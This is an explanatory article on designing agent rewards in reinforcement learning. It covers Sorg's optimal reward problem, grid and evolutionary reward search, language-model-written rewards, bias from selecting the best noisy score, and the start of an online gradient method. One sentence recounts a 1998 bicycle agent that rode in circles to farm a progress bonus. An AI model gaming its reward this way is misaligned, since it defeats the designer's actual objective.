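# Designing an agent's reward: tuning it from live experience or searching for it in a simulator

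## Why an agent's reward may differ from its designer's objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with agents acting step by step to maximize a number that represents their goal. An agent can be a chess program, a robot or a simulated animal, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A *reward function* turns what happened into a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, often probabilistic, that it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The *return* combines rewards over time. It can be a sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum in which a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. A good policy has a high expected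 return.

An agent can arrive at good behaviour by planning, learning or both. A planning agent has a model of its environment that predicts the state each action would lead to. Before every move, it uses the model to work out how much reward each possible sequence of actions would bring. The number of steps it looks ahead is its *planning depth*. A learning agent acts, observes the reward that follows, and adjusts its policy or its estimates of how good each action is. Many agents do both, learning a model from experience and then planning with it.

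In the standard setup, the designer judges the agent by the same reward function that the agent plans or learns from. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Michigan, separates these two uses. The *objective reward* expresses what the designer wants and is used to judge the agent. The *agent reward* guides the agent's planning or learning, and the designer may set it to something else. For example, suppose a designer wants a chess program to win as often as possible. A reward for wins alone comes once a game, which gives the program little to learn from. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen comes much sooner, though the designer doesn't value taking queens for its own sake.

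The designer's objective and the agent's reward go by several names. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first posed the problem with evolution in the designer's place, so they call the two "fitness" and "reward". Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, call them "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" rewards. The designer may also see more than the agent does, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this in its definition of goals that belong to someone other than the agent.

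### The optimal reward problem

A *lifetime* is one continuous run of an agent, from its initial state to the end of its use or of the experiment. It can contain many games or trials, with the agent learning throughout. Write $M$ for the environment and $G(R)$ for an agent with agent reward $R$, everything else about the agent staying as it is. Putting $G(R)$ into $M$ produces a history $h$ of observations and actions, and $U_O(h)$ is the *objective return* of that history: the objective reward summed or averaged over the lifetime. The designer has some set $\mathcal{R}$ of rewards to choose from. The *optimal reward problem*, in Sorg's formulation, is to find

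$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right].$$

The agent reward $R$ enters this formula only through the agent's actions, which affect the history. The objective reward determines the history's score, regardless of how much agent reward the agent collects.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, also averages over a distribution of environments. This changes little, because a single environment that starts by picking one of them at random is equivalent. It matters more in practice whether the score includes the agent's performance during learning. The formula in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of methods in which language models write reward functions, has the same form but scores only the trained policy. The lifetime version also counts the mistakes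 the agent makes while learning. Those mistakes matter if the agent learns after deployment, but a designer who trains in simulation can ignore them.

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the objective reward, then the best reward in $\mathcal{R}$ does at least as well as the objective reward, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value of any member. This holds even when the agent discounts its rewards and the designer does not. But it applies only to the exact maximiser and to expected return. A real search scores each reward on a finite number of noisy runs, so it may choose one that scored well by luck, and Sorg's experiments only approximate $R^*$.

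The other property is that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. An agent is a mapping from histories to probabilities of actions. If the designer could install any such mapping, without limits on memory, computing time or knowledge, the best one under the objective reward would already achieve the highest possible expected objective return in that environment. Changing the agent's reward could only produce another mapping from the same set, so it could not improve on that return. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, offered this as a conjecture; the dissertation a year later treats it as a consequence of the definitions.

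Any benefit must therefore come from the agent being *bounded*, meaning that its planning, memory, model or experience is too limited for it to act optimally. It isn't obvious that a bounded agent should benefit either, because, as Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others. The argument that it can benefit relies on examples where a different reward lets the agent achieve something useful that it otherwise couldn't.

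One example from Sorg and colleagues is a small maze with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the objective reward is 1 per worm. The agent learns a model of the maze and plans with it. The next worm can be up to 8 steps away, so an agent with a planning depth below 8 sometimes finds no reward in any of its plans, rates all actions equal and picks one at random. Sorg and colleagues let the agent reward include a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. The bonus draws the agent towards the actions it has left untried longest, so it patrols the maze systematically.

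They tuned the weights of the two terms separately for planning depths from 0 to 9 and tested each result over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, and no reward helps. At depth 8 and beyond, no reward beats the objective reward. At the depths in between, the bonus helps a good deal. At some of them, an agent with the tuned reward does at least as well as an agent with the objective reward that plans two steps further ahead.

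In a variant of the maze, planning towards the true objective with a bad model does far worse than moving at random. The agent plans without a depth limit, but it cannot see the worm until it stands on it, and its model ignores where it has already looked. Over 200,000 steps, Sorg's figures work out at about 1,200 worms for an agent moving at random and fewer than two for the agent planning with the objective reward, which keeps going back to the same empty corner. With the bonus, the same planning agent eats about 14,900. An agent that properly tracks where the worm could be eats about 23,000. The researchers built these mazes to bring the effect out, so the size of the gain does not predict the gain on other tasks, but the results do establish that the effect exists and that it depends on the agent's particular limitation.

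### Fish-or-Bait

Limited time is also a bound, and Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows how it affects the best reward. The world is a 6-by-6 grid with some barriers, an endless supply of worms in one corner and an endless supply of fish in another. The agent can eat worms on the spot or carry one at a time to the fish, which it can eat only if it has a worm as bait. The objective reward is 0.04 for eating a worm, 1.0 for eating a fish and 0 otherwise. An agent that stays in the worm corner and eats at every step earns 0.04 a step, so fishing yields more reward only if a round trip takes fewer than 25 steps. Fishing is also much harder to learn, because the agent has to carry its bait past many chances to eat it.

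The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move from $s$ to $s'$ it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

The agent moves its old estimate towards the reward it just received plus the value of the best next action, discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$, with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$. It takes the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random to explore.

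The agent reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of three conditions: having just eaten a fish, having just eaten a worm, and neither. Sorg tried a grid of values for all three, separately for lifetimes (he calls them horizons) of 1,000 to 50,000 steps. He compared these rewards with a strengthened version of the objective reward, in which he added the best constant $c$ to all three numbers. The constant doesn't change how worms and fish rank, but it shifts long-run values by $c/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 times $c$. Because the Q-learner's table starts at zero, this shift changes how attractive untried actions look compared with tried ones.

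The best agent reward produced more objective return than the objective reward at every lifetime length. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the margin was small and nearly all the objective return came from worms. At 26,000 steps, the best reward led the agent to switch to fish, and the margin jumped. Agents with the objective reward switched only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps, and from that length on they trailed by roughly 450 units of objective return.

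The best reward depends on the length of the agent's lifetime and can contradict the designer's preferences. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For shorter lifetimes, the best reward is slightly positive for eating worms and zero for eating fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, and the best reward is high for worms and strongly negative for fish, even though the designer values fish most. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward is high for fish and strongly negative for worms. The designer values worms too, but an agent rewarded for eating them eats its bait before it can fish.

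The best agent reward need not be a rescaled or smoothed version of the objective. It can reverse the designer's preferences when that suits the agent, the environment and the length of the run. Sorg also found that more random exploration makes the switch to fish come later, because the agent eats more of its bait by accident. If a designer found a reward in 20,000-step trials and then ran the agent for 50,000 steps, that reward would penalise the behaviour needed in the longer run.

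### Tuning during a lifetime, or searching before it

*Online reward tuning* changes the agent reward during a single lifetime, using experience from that lifetime. While the agent acts under its current reward, the designer's procedure records the objective reward, estimates which change to the agent reward would raise the objective return, and makes that change. The agent keeps its memory, model and estimates after the change. It cannot start over, so any objective return it loses under a poor reward counts against it.

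*Offline reward search* simulates complete lifetimes under different *candidate rewards*, starting each lifetime with a fresh agent. It scores each candidate by its objective return, usually averaged over several runs, and fixes the best one before the agent goes into use. Sorg found the Fish-or-Bait rewards this way.

"Changing the reward" can mean changing its value or changing the rule that produces it. The patrol bonus in the maze has a different value at almost every step, but its rule stays the same. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes revising a rule's parameters from applying a fixed rule to changing inputs, and calls only the first "dynamic". By that definition, an agent with the patrol bonus has a fixed reward, and online tuning would mean adjusting the bonus's weight while the agent runs.

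Discussions of the choice tend to conflate three questions: whether the reward changes within a lifetime or between lifetimes, whether the experience is real or simulated, and whether the procedure follows a gradient (an estimate of which small change would help) or tries out candidate rewards. This is understandable, because the earliest methods differ on all three. The exhaustive search of 2009 tried out candidates in simulation, between lifetimes. The policy gradient method for rewards, which Sorg and colleagues introduced in 2010, follows a gradient within one lifetime, using the agent's live experience.

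Later work covers the other combinations. Zheng and colleagues use a gradient to adjust the reward, but over many simulated lifetimes. Each lifetime begins with a new task and a randomly initialised policy, and only the reward carries over. They then test the reward by training new agents on it. A method can also adjust the reward within one run without using a gradient for it. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a video game. Each agent's reward was its own weighting of game events, and the objective was to win. During training, mutated copies of the better agents and their rewards replaced the weaker ones. The paper reasonably describes this as an "online evolutionary process", although every match took place in a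 simulator.

Trying candidate rewards within a run also differs from comparing them over whole lifetimes. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), two AI systems, a solver and an auditor, keep adapting while an outer procedure tries one reward setting after another and observes only the outcome of each. How well a setting performs then depends on when it is tried, because the two systems have already adapted to earlier settings. Something similar happens in the language-model methods when a designer chooses what *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a warm start, in which training under a revised reward begins from an earlier policy. The trials look separate but become closer to one long lifetime in which the reward changes. The word "online" therefore doesn't specify whether a method used real equipment or had a gradient available.

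### Three neighbouring subjects

Despite its similar name, offline reinforcement learning has little in common with offline reward search. It learns a policy from a fixed dataset of past experience, whereas the search generates new experience for every candidate reward. The optimal reward problem takes the objective as given, while inverse reinforcement learning infers an unknown objective, typically from someone's behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a closely related approach, which treats the reward that a designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer actually wanted.

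Potential-based shaping comes nearest. It adds to the objective reward a term of the form

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is a fixed function that scores states, and under standard conditions this leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. Along any path the discounted terms cancel in pairs until only a contribution from the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. That rules out the failure in a well-known bicycle experiment of 1998, which Bahrpeyma recounts, where an agent with a bonus for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus for ever. But the guarantee concerns optimal policies, and it makes no reference to the agent that has to find one. A reward that punishes a short-lived agent for eating fish falls outside it, and in Fish-or-Bait that was the reward that worked.

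## Searching for a reward by testing candidates in a simulator

Sorg found the Fish-or-Bait rewards without a theory of which reward ought to suit a slow learner. He tried a grid of rewards in simulation and kept the ones that did best. Offline reward searches have become far more elaborate since, but they still follow the same steps:

1. Choose the set of candidate rewards.
2. Draw an environment from the range in which the agent will have to work.
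3. Put a fresh agent into it and run a whole lifetime under one candidate reward.
4. Score the resulting history with the objective reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every candidate has $N$ scores, average them, and keep the candidate with the highest average.

For a candidate $R$, this average estimates the expectation in the optimal reward problem:

$$\hat{U}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_O(h_i), \qquad h_i \sim M_i\langle G(R)\rangle,$$

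where $M_i$ is the environment drawn for run $i$.

The search uses only the agent's scores, so the agent can be any program that accepts a reward function. However, the designer needs a simulator they can restart at will and must simulate a full lifetime for every repeat of every candidate. When computing time is fixed, testing more candidates, repeating each test more often, or making each run longer and more realistic leaves less time for the other two.

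### Trying every reward on a grid

In their 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a grid of candidates. One of their worlds, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 6-by-6 grid with barriers that divide it into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water throughout each lifetime, but which corners these are changes between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and the objective return is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking earns nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. To eat often, the agent therefore has to keep walking between food and water.

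The agent learns by Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. A candidate reward assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst, and the grid held 3,240 such rewards. The best of them was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. The 0.04 difference between that row's two values works as a penalty for thirst, although the designer attaches no value to water.

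Singh and colleagues then plotted, for each size of thirst penalty, the best objective return that any reward with that penalty achieved. The curve peaks at 0.04. Only rewards with penalties in a narrow positive range beat the best reward that ignored thirst. With larger penalties, the agent was thirsty less often but also ate less, because it spent too much time on water. A designer searching in steps of 0.1 would have missed the peak, since such a grid contains neither −0.05 nor −0.01. The range of values to try is usually easy to guess, but the spacing is harder, and too coarse a grid can make a useful kind of reward look ineffective.

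The rewards in this comparison that ignored thirst were also found by search. They could take any two values, one for when the agent was not hungry and one for when it was hungry. Many of the four-value rewards beat the best of them throughout the agent's lifetime. A simpler reward, positive when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly.

Singh and colleagues also tested each reward with several learning rates and exploration rates and kept its best average. This makes the comparison fairer, because a reward is not ranked lower for being paired with a learning rate that suits another. But it multiplies the number of runs, and the search selects a reward together with its learning settings. If a designer later changes those settings, a different reward might perform best.

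Their second world shows why a search should score whole lifetimes. It has two boxes that can hold food, which escapes unless the agent eats it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the lifetime is 20,000 steps and no food appears during the first 10,000, so a search that scored only the first half would have given every candidate zero. The winning reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore learned to open boxes long before they held food, and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

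The boxes experiment needed more than 54,000 candidates because the reward could depend on the state of both boxes as well as on hunger. Each added condition multiplies the number of candidates. With ten possible values per condition, four conditions give 10,000 rewards and eight give 100 million. Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search because they wanted to study the winning rewards, and left more efficient methods to later work.

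### Breeding reward programs

Instead of using a grid, genetic programming starts from a population of random programs, each of which computes a reward from the state. It scores each program by running agents with that reward, discards the poor programs, and fills the next generation with altered and recombined copies of the better ones. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) applied this method to Hungry-Thirsty in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. The designer no longer chooses the values that a reward may take, but still chooses which variables the programs can use.

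Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how extra variables affect the search in the same world. Given only hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best one found by exhaustive search, because evolution could settle on values between the grid points. Niekum then added the agent's two coordinates, which made the space of programs considerably larger. This search lagged behind the two-variable search until about the tenth generation, then overtook it and ended slightly ahead. In two further tests, he added two and then four "distractor" variables, random whole numbers between 0 and 4 unrelated to the task, and these slowed progress relatively little.

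This suggests that a designer who is unsure whether a variable matters should include it, which would be very bad advice for a grid search. I would be cautious about generalizing this, though, because pure noise is about the easiest kind of irrelevant variable to discard. A variable that correlates with success only in the simulator would be harder to discard.

Niekum and colleagues said reward search should be most useful when agents face many different environments, when the environment changes during an agent's lifetime, and when lifetimes are short. In an annotated bibliography, W. Langdon notes that the gain in Niekum and colleagues' experiments looks slight in an unchanging world and larger in changing worlds and for short-lived agents, which fits the Fish-or-Bait results.

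### Rewards written by a language model

Random programs are mostly useless, so genetic programming spends many runs on rewards that no engineer would consider. A language model that can write code starts from much better guesses. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the method that most later work takes as its baseline. It uses GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, and repeats three steps:

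- **Generation.** GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code, without any reward code, and a sentence describing the task. It writes 16 reward functions as Python programs. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
- **Training.** Each working reward trains a policy in a fast simulator, and a task metric, such as the rate of success, scores the policy. This metric is the objective.
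- **Reflection.** A script lists how each component of the best reward, and the task metric, changed over the course of training. GPT-4 receives this summary with the reward's code and writes the next 16 candidates as revisions of it.

The reflection step reports how each reward component changed during training, because a low score alone doesn't show which part of a reward is at fault. A component that stays flat throughout training, for example, probably isn't teaching the policy anything. When Ma and colleagues left out the components and reported only the task metric, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

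Ma and colleagues ran Eureka's loop for five rounds and restarted it five times, producing up to 400 candidate rewards per task. The 29 tasks covered ten simulated robots, from four-legged walkers to pairs of human-like hands. They compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and report that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, made up of all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. However, the comparison should have favoured the experts, because the training settings suited their rewards.

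Eureka scores only the finished policy, and that score depends on how training proceeds. In one demonstration, Ma and colleagues trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. A policy trained from scratch with a Eureka reward couldn't complete a single spin, so a search that tested the reward only this way would have rejected it. With the same reward, a policy that had first learned to turn the pen to random orientations spun it many times in a row.

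When candidates are written in rounds, the designer has to choose between more candidates per round and more rounds. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied both numbers in *R2E*. Their method is based on Eureka, which continues from the best reward of the latest round even when that round went badly. To avoid this, their method keeps the five best rewards found so far. It also gives the language model three sets of instructions: one for writing unusual rewards, one for cautiously repairing the current best, and one for combining two good rewards. Early rounds mostly use the first set, and later rounds mostly use the other two.

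The main experiments used five rounds of 16 candidates on 14 robot tasks. On six of these, Chang and colleagues give an average on a scale where 0 is the result of training on the bare task metric and 1 that of the experts' reward. Their method reached 2.49 and Eureka 1.46, with the same language model behind both. Results for different splits of the budget on Pen, a task for two simulated hands, were as follows:

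| Rounds | Candidates per round | Candidates in all | Success rate on Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 16 | 112 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 | 0.95 |

On this task, testing 40 candidates over five rounds did better than testing 48 over three, and 20 over five rounds did much better than 16 in a single round. The order was the same on the other two tasks tested, though on one of them the difference in results between 40 and 48 candidates was smaller than the spread between training runs. With a small budget, it seems better to spread the candidates over several rounds. Returns are diminishing by 80 candidates, at least on the first task.

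Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, keep parts of rewards instead of whole ones. A candidate is a weighted sum of modules, each aimed at one aspect of the task:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k} w_k\, m_k(s,a).$$

The weights combine the language model's assessment of each module with a measure of how closely the module's reward tracked performance during training. Successful modules stay in a common pool for later rounds. If every new variant scores too far below the best so far, the search discards the round and returns to the previous pool.

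Liu and colleagues report results for 17 tasks in two groups, and this method had the highest average in both. It averaged 3.29 on the normalised scale for seven tasks, against Eureka's 2.14, and had a success rate of 0.71 on the other ten, against Eureka's 0.66. But it came first on only six of the 17 individual tasks, while Eureka came first on eight. Its higher averages come from large wins on a few tasks, so a designer with one particular task in mind can't conclude much from them. The same method's score can also differ between papers. On Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, Eureka scores 6.6 in Chang and colleagues' comparison and 12.4 in Liu and colleagues', which used a different language model.

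### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A new reward costs a few cents to write, but measuring how good it is can take hours of training. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds its search around screening candidates with a quicker test. The task is to steer a robot through a crowd of up to 20 simulated people in a 12-by-12-metre square. A language model revises a population of eight rewards in three stages.

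| Stage | What scores a candidate | Rounds | Training per candidate in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Agreement with simple rules on recorded journeys | 10 | None |
| II | 50 short test episodes with a small policy | 16 | 8,000 steps |
| III | 500 test episodes with the full policy | 3 | 10 million steps |

Stage I involves no learning at all. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 scenarios with ten recorded journeys each, some good and some bad. At each moment of a scenario, a fixed rule ranks the ten journeys, giving priority to success, then progress, then collisions. The candidate reward ranks the same journeys by the reward they have accumulated. The candidate's score is the average agreement between the two rankings:

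$$\text{Score}(R) = \frac{\bar\rho_1 + \bar\rho_2 + \dots + \bar\rho_{100}}{100}.$$

Here $\bar\rho_j$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the roughly 200 moments in scenario $j$. This correlation is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. A round takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The language model then receives the scores and produces the next eight rewards by altering, combining or replacing the current ones.

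This test catches rewards that rank bad journeys above good ones, but it can't show whether an agent could learn from the reward. The Fish-or-Bait reward that punished eating fish would have failed a test like this because it ranks journeys in the opposite order to the objective, yet it was the best reward for an agent with too little time.

Stage II resumes training on a small scale. In each of 16 rounds, a new small policy trains for 8,000 steps under each of the eight candidate rewards. The language model receives several measures of the resulting behaviour, including success rate, travel time and distance kept from people, and edits the reward to correct what went wrong. The 128 runs together take about a million steps, a tenth of one full training run. Stage III repeats the process with full training for three rounds. Zhao and colleagues write that only a small subset of candidates reaches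 this stage, but their pseudocode keeps all eight. If the pseudocode is right, the method saves computation by using full training in only three of its 29 rounds, not by dropping candidates.

When people changed direction unpredictably, the robot trained with EvoNav's final reward had a success rate of 93.2% and a collision rate of 4.5%. The rates were 86.7% and 10.0% with Eureka's reward, and 89.4% and 7.9% with the hand-written reward that came with the navigation system. The kind of policy was the same in all three cases. However, the robot spent nearly twice as large a share of its time in the space that people were about to enter with EvoNav's reward as with the hand-written one, and the share with Eureka's reward was almost the same as with EvoNav's. A designer who cares about that kind of discomfort has to give it enough weight in the objective before the search begins.

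The results after each stage show what the expensive part bought:

| Stages used | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| I and II | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| I, II and III | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the gain in success came from Stage II. Full training, which included Stage III, added 0.3 percentage points, less than the reported spread of 0.6. It also cut collisions by 1.4 points but increased timeouts, so it seems to have made the robot more cautious. Whether Stage III was worthwhile depends on how much worse a collision is than a timeout.

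The method relies on low-compute tests ranking rewards in roughly the same order as full training would. A designer can check this in a small trial by running a handful of candidates through both the tests and full training, then measuring the correlation between the two rankings. Zhao and colleagues instead support the assumption with a plot in which the spread of performance looks similar at all three stages and nearly identical at the last two. This doesn't establish that the rankings agree, because two stages can have identical spreads and still rank the candidates in opposite orders.

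That trial is worth running when the quick test is just a shorter training run, because a short run is a short lifetime, and the best reward in Fish-or-Bait changed with the length of the lifetime. Liu and colleagues trained policies for 3,000 epochs (passes of the training algorithm) during their search and for 20,000 in the final test. On the three tasks where they checked, their full method picked rewards that stayed best in the longer test. When they removed parts of the method, it frequently picked rewards that did well in the search but worse in the final test. They suspect overfitting, but rewards that speed up early learning and then limit further improvement would produce the same pattern.

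### When no program can compute the score

So far the objective has been something a program can measure. In *WATERFALL*, Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such a measure. They train separate policies with each of ten candidate rewards. At fixed points during training, a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, compares videos of the resulting behaviour two candidates at a time. The comparisons follow a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records and needs about 25 matches instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. A second step then determines, for each candidate, whether to continue, give up, revise the reward or declare the task solved.

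The number of episodes the judge sees also matters, because one video may show a lucky episode. Triantafyllidis and colleagues took a fixed set of ten trained candidates, two of which had clearly solved the task, and varied how many episodes of each the judge received. With one episode, a successful candidate came first in only 16 of 30 trials. With three, a successful candidate came first in all 12 trials, and with five or more, both were always among the top-ranked candidates. With three episodes per candidate, the judge's preference agreed with measured success in 169 of 180 comparisons.

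They also checked all 11 cases where the system had declared a task solved. The judge had seen videos from one typical training run, while they checked every run with the same reward. In ten cases, at least 80% of the runs completed the task at least half the time. In the eleventh, only six of ten runs did. A reward can therefore seem to work in one run and still fail in nearly half of the others.

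### Why the winner's score is too high

Chance affects training so much that two runs with the same reward can end with very different scores. The average over a few runs is an unbiased estimate for a candidate picked in advance, but it tends to be too high for the candidate with the highest average, because that high average is partly luck.

Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, with a true score of 0.50, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest measured score will average about 0.68, so the designer would report an improvement of 0.18 even though no candidate is better than the others.

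In general, write the measured score of candidate $k$ as $X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$, its true score plus noise, and let $k^*$ be the candidate with the highest measured score. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), on automatic revision of the software around a language model, gives a limit on the expected overstatement among $K$ candidates:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X_{k^*} - \mu_{k^*}\right] \le s\sqrt{2\ln K},$$

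where $s$ is the scale of the noise. The winner's score is wrong by exactly the winner's own noise, which can't be greater than the largest noise among all the candidates. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, that largest value averages at most $s\sqrt{2\ln K}$.

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, from $2.4s$ for 16 to $3.5s$ for 400. Averaging $m$ independent runs per candidate divides $s$ by $\sqrt{m}$, so using four runs instead of one halves the limit but takes four times as much simulation.

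How far the winner falls short in practice depends on how much the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement, for scores from a fresh set of tests, as

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 2.5 for 100. The winner's real advantage over the average candidate is $h^2\sigma\kappa_K$. Picking the top scorer therefore still makes sense if the candidates differ at all, but its score tends to overstate how good it is. The problem should be worst late in a search, when most candidates are slight variations on the same good reward and chance accounts for most of the differences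 in their scores.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for reward search. The agents had to solve small grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward consisted of 12 numbers that set how much the agent gained from seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or opening and closing things. Metoyer compared choosing 120 candidates at random with choosing 120 by CMA-ES, a standard method that draws each generation of candidates from a region around the better ones so far. Metoyer used each candidate to train three agents on each of two tasks, and scored it by the agents' average success rate over the whole of training. Metoyer then took the top three candidates from each method and trained ten new agents per task with each.

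| Search method | Score in the search | Score in fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

In the search, CMA-ES appeared to beat random choice by about 0.1. In the fresh runs, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than they had in the search, and every random finalist scored above all three. The CMA-ES finalists also changed order, so a designer who had stopped after the search would have picked a different reward.

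Metoyer suggests that selection from noisy scores explains the fall, and labels this as an interpretation made after the fact. It can't be the full explanation, because selection should have made the random finalists' scores fall too, and they rose. Some of the difference may be luck, since each group had only three finalists and the two groups used different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run). The table shows that with three runs per task, errors of 0.1 or more are common and can be larger than the differences the search is meant to find. It doesn't show that random search is the better method.

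Metoyer also used the fresh runs to choose the best of the three finalists. That makes these scores slightly too high as well, although choosing among three inflates a score much less than choosing among 120. Metoyer therefore trained another 20 agents per task for the final comparison, and found no reliable difference on the two training tasks between the reward from CMA-ES and the one from random search. A careful search needs three separate sets of runs: one with many candidates and few repeats, one with a few finalists and more repeats, and a last set that plays no part in any choice. Guaranteeing that the winner is close to the best candidate takes even more runs.

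Without that last set, comparisons favour whoever searched more. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated contests between two systems in which each reported the best score among its own variants. A fair contest would have given each side half the wins, but a system with 20 variants beat one with five in 71% of trials, and with 100 variants it won 88%. A search over 400 rewards has the same advantage over an expert who wrote one. Ma and colleagues avoided most of this bias by training five new policies with each final reward, including the expert's, and reporting the average. Chang and colleagues also tested their winners on five seeds, as did Liu and colleagues. Scores from new runs like these are the ones to look for when judging someone else's reward, and if a report gives only the best score from the search, a few new runs are the first thing to ask for.

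## Tuning the reward while a planning agent runs

Most of the searches in the previous section use nothing about the agent except its score. But the person who wrote a planning agent's planner knows exactly how it turns rewards into actions. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) use that knowledge in a method called Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD). As far as they knew, it was the first algorithm to improve an agent's reward during a single lifetime.

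An ordinary policy gradient method uses experience to estimate which small change in a policy's parameters would raise the return. A planning agent usually has no such parameters, and its actions depend on its model, its planning depth and its reward. If the model and depth are fixed, only a change in the reward can change the agent's behaviour. The numbers that define the reward therefore act as policy parameters, and a policy gradient method can adjust them. To do so, it must also calculate how a small change in the reward affects the planner's probability of choosing each action.

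### The agent and its update

In PGRD the agent reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$R(i,o,a;\theta) = \theta^{\top}\phi(i,o,a).$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $a$ is an action and $i$ is the agent's internal state, a summary of its history such as how long ago it visited each place. The vector $\phi$ holds the features and $\theta$ holds their weights, which PGRD tunes. The designer can give each observation-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The reward is then a table with one adjustable entry per pair.

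At each time step $t$, the following happens:

1. The agent plans to depth $d$ with its model $T$ and its current reward, which gives a value $Q_t(a)$ for each available action.
2. It picks an action $a_t$ at random, with probabilities given by the softmax formula
$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\tau Q_t(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q_t(b)}}.$$
3. The environment produces the next observation, and the designer's procedure records the objective reward $r_{t+1}$.
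4. The procedure updates a vector called the eligibility trace:
$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + \nabla_\theta \ln \mu(a_t).$$
5. It updates the reward weights:
$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha_t\left(r_{t+1}\, z_{t+1} - \lambda\theta_t\right).$$
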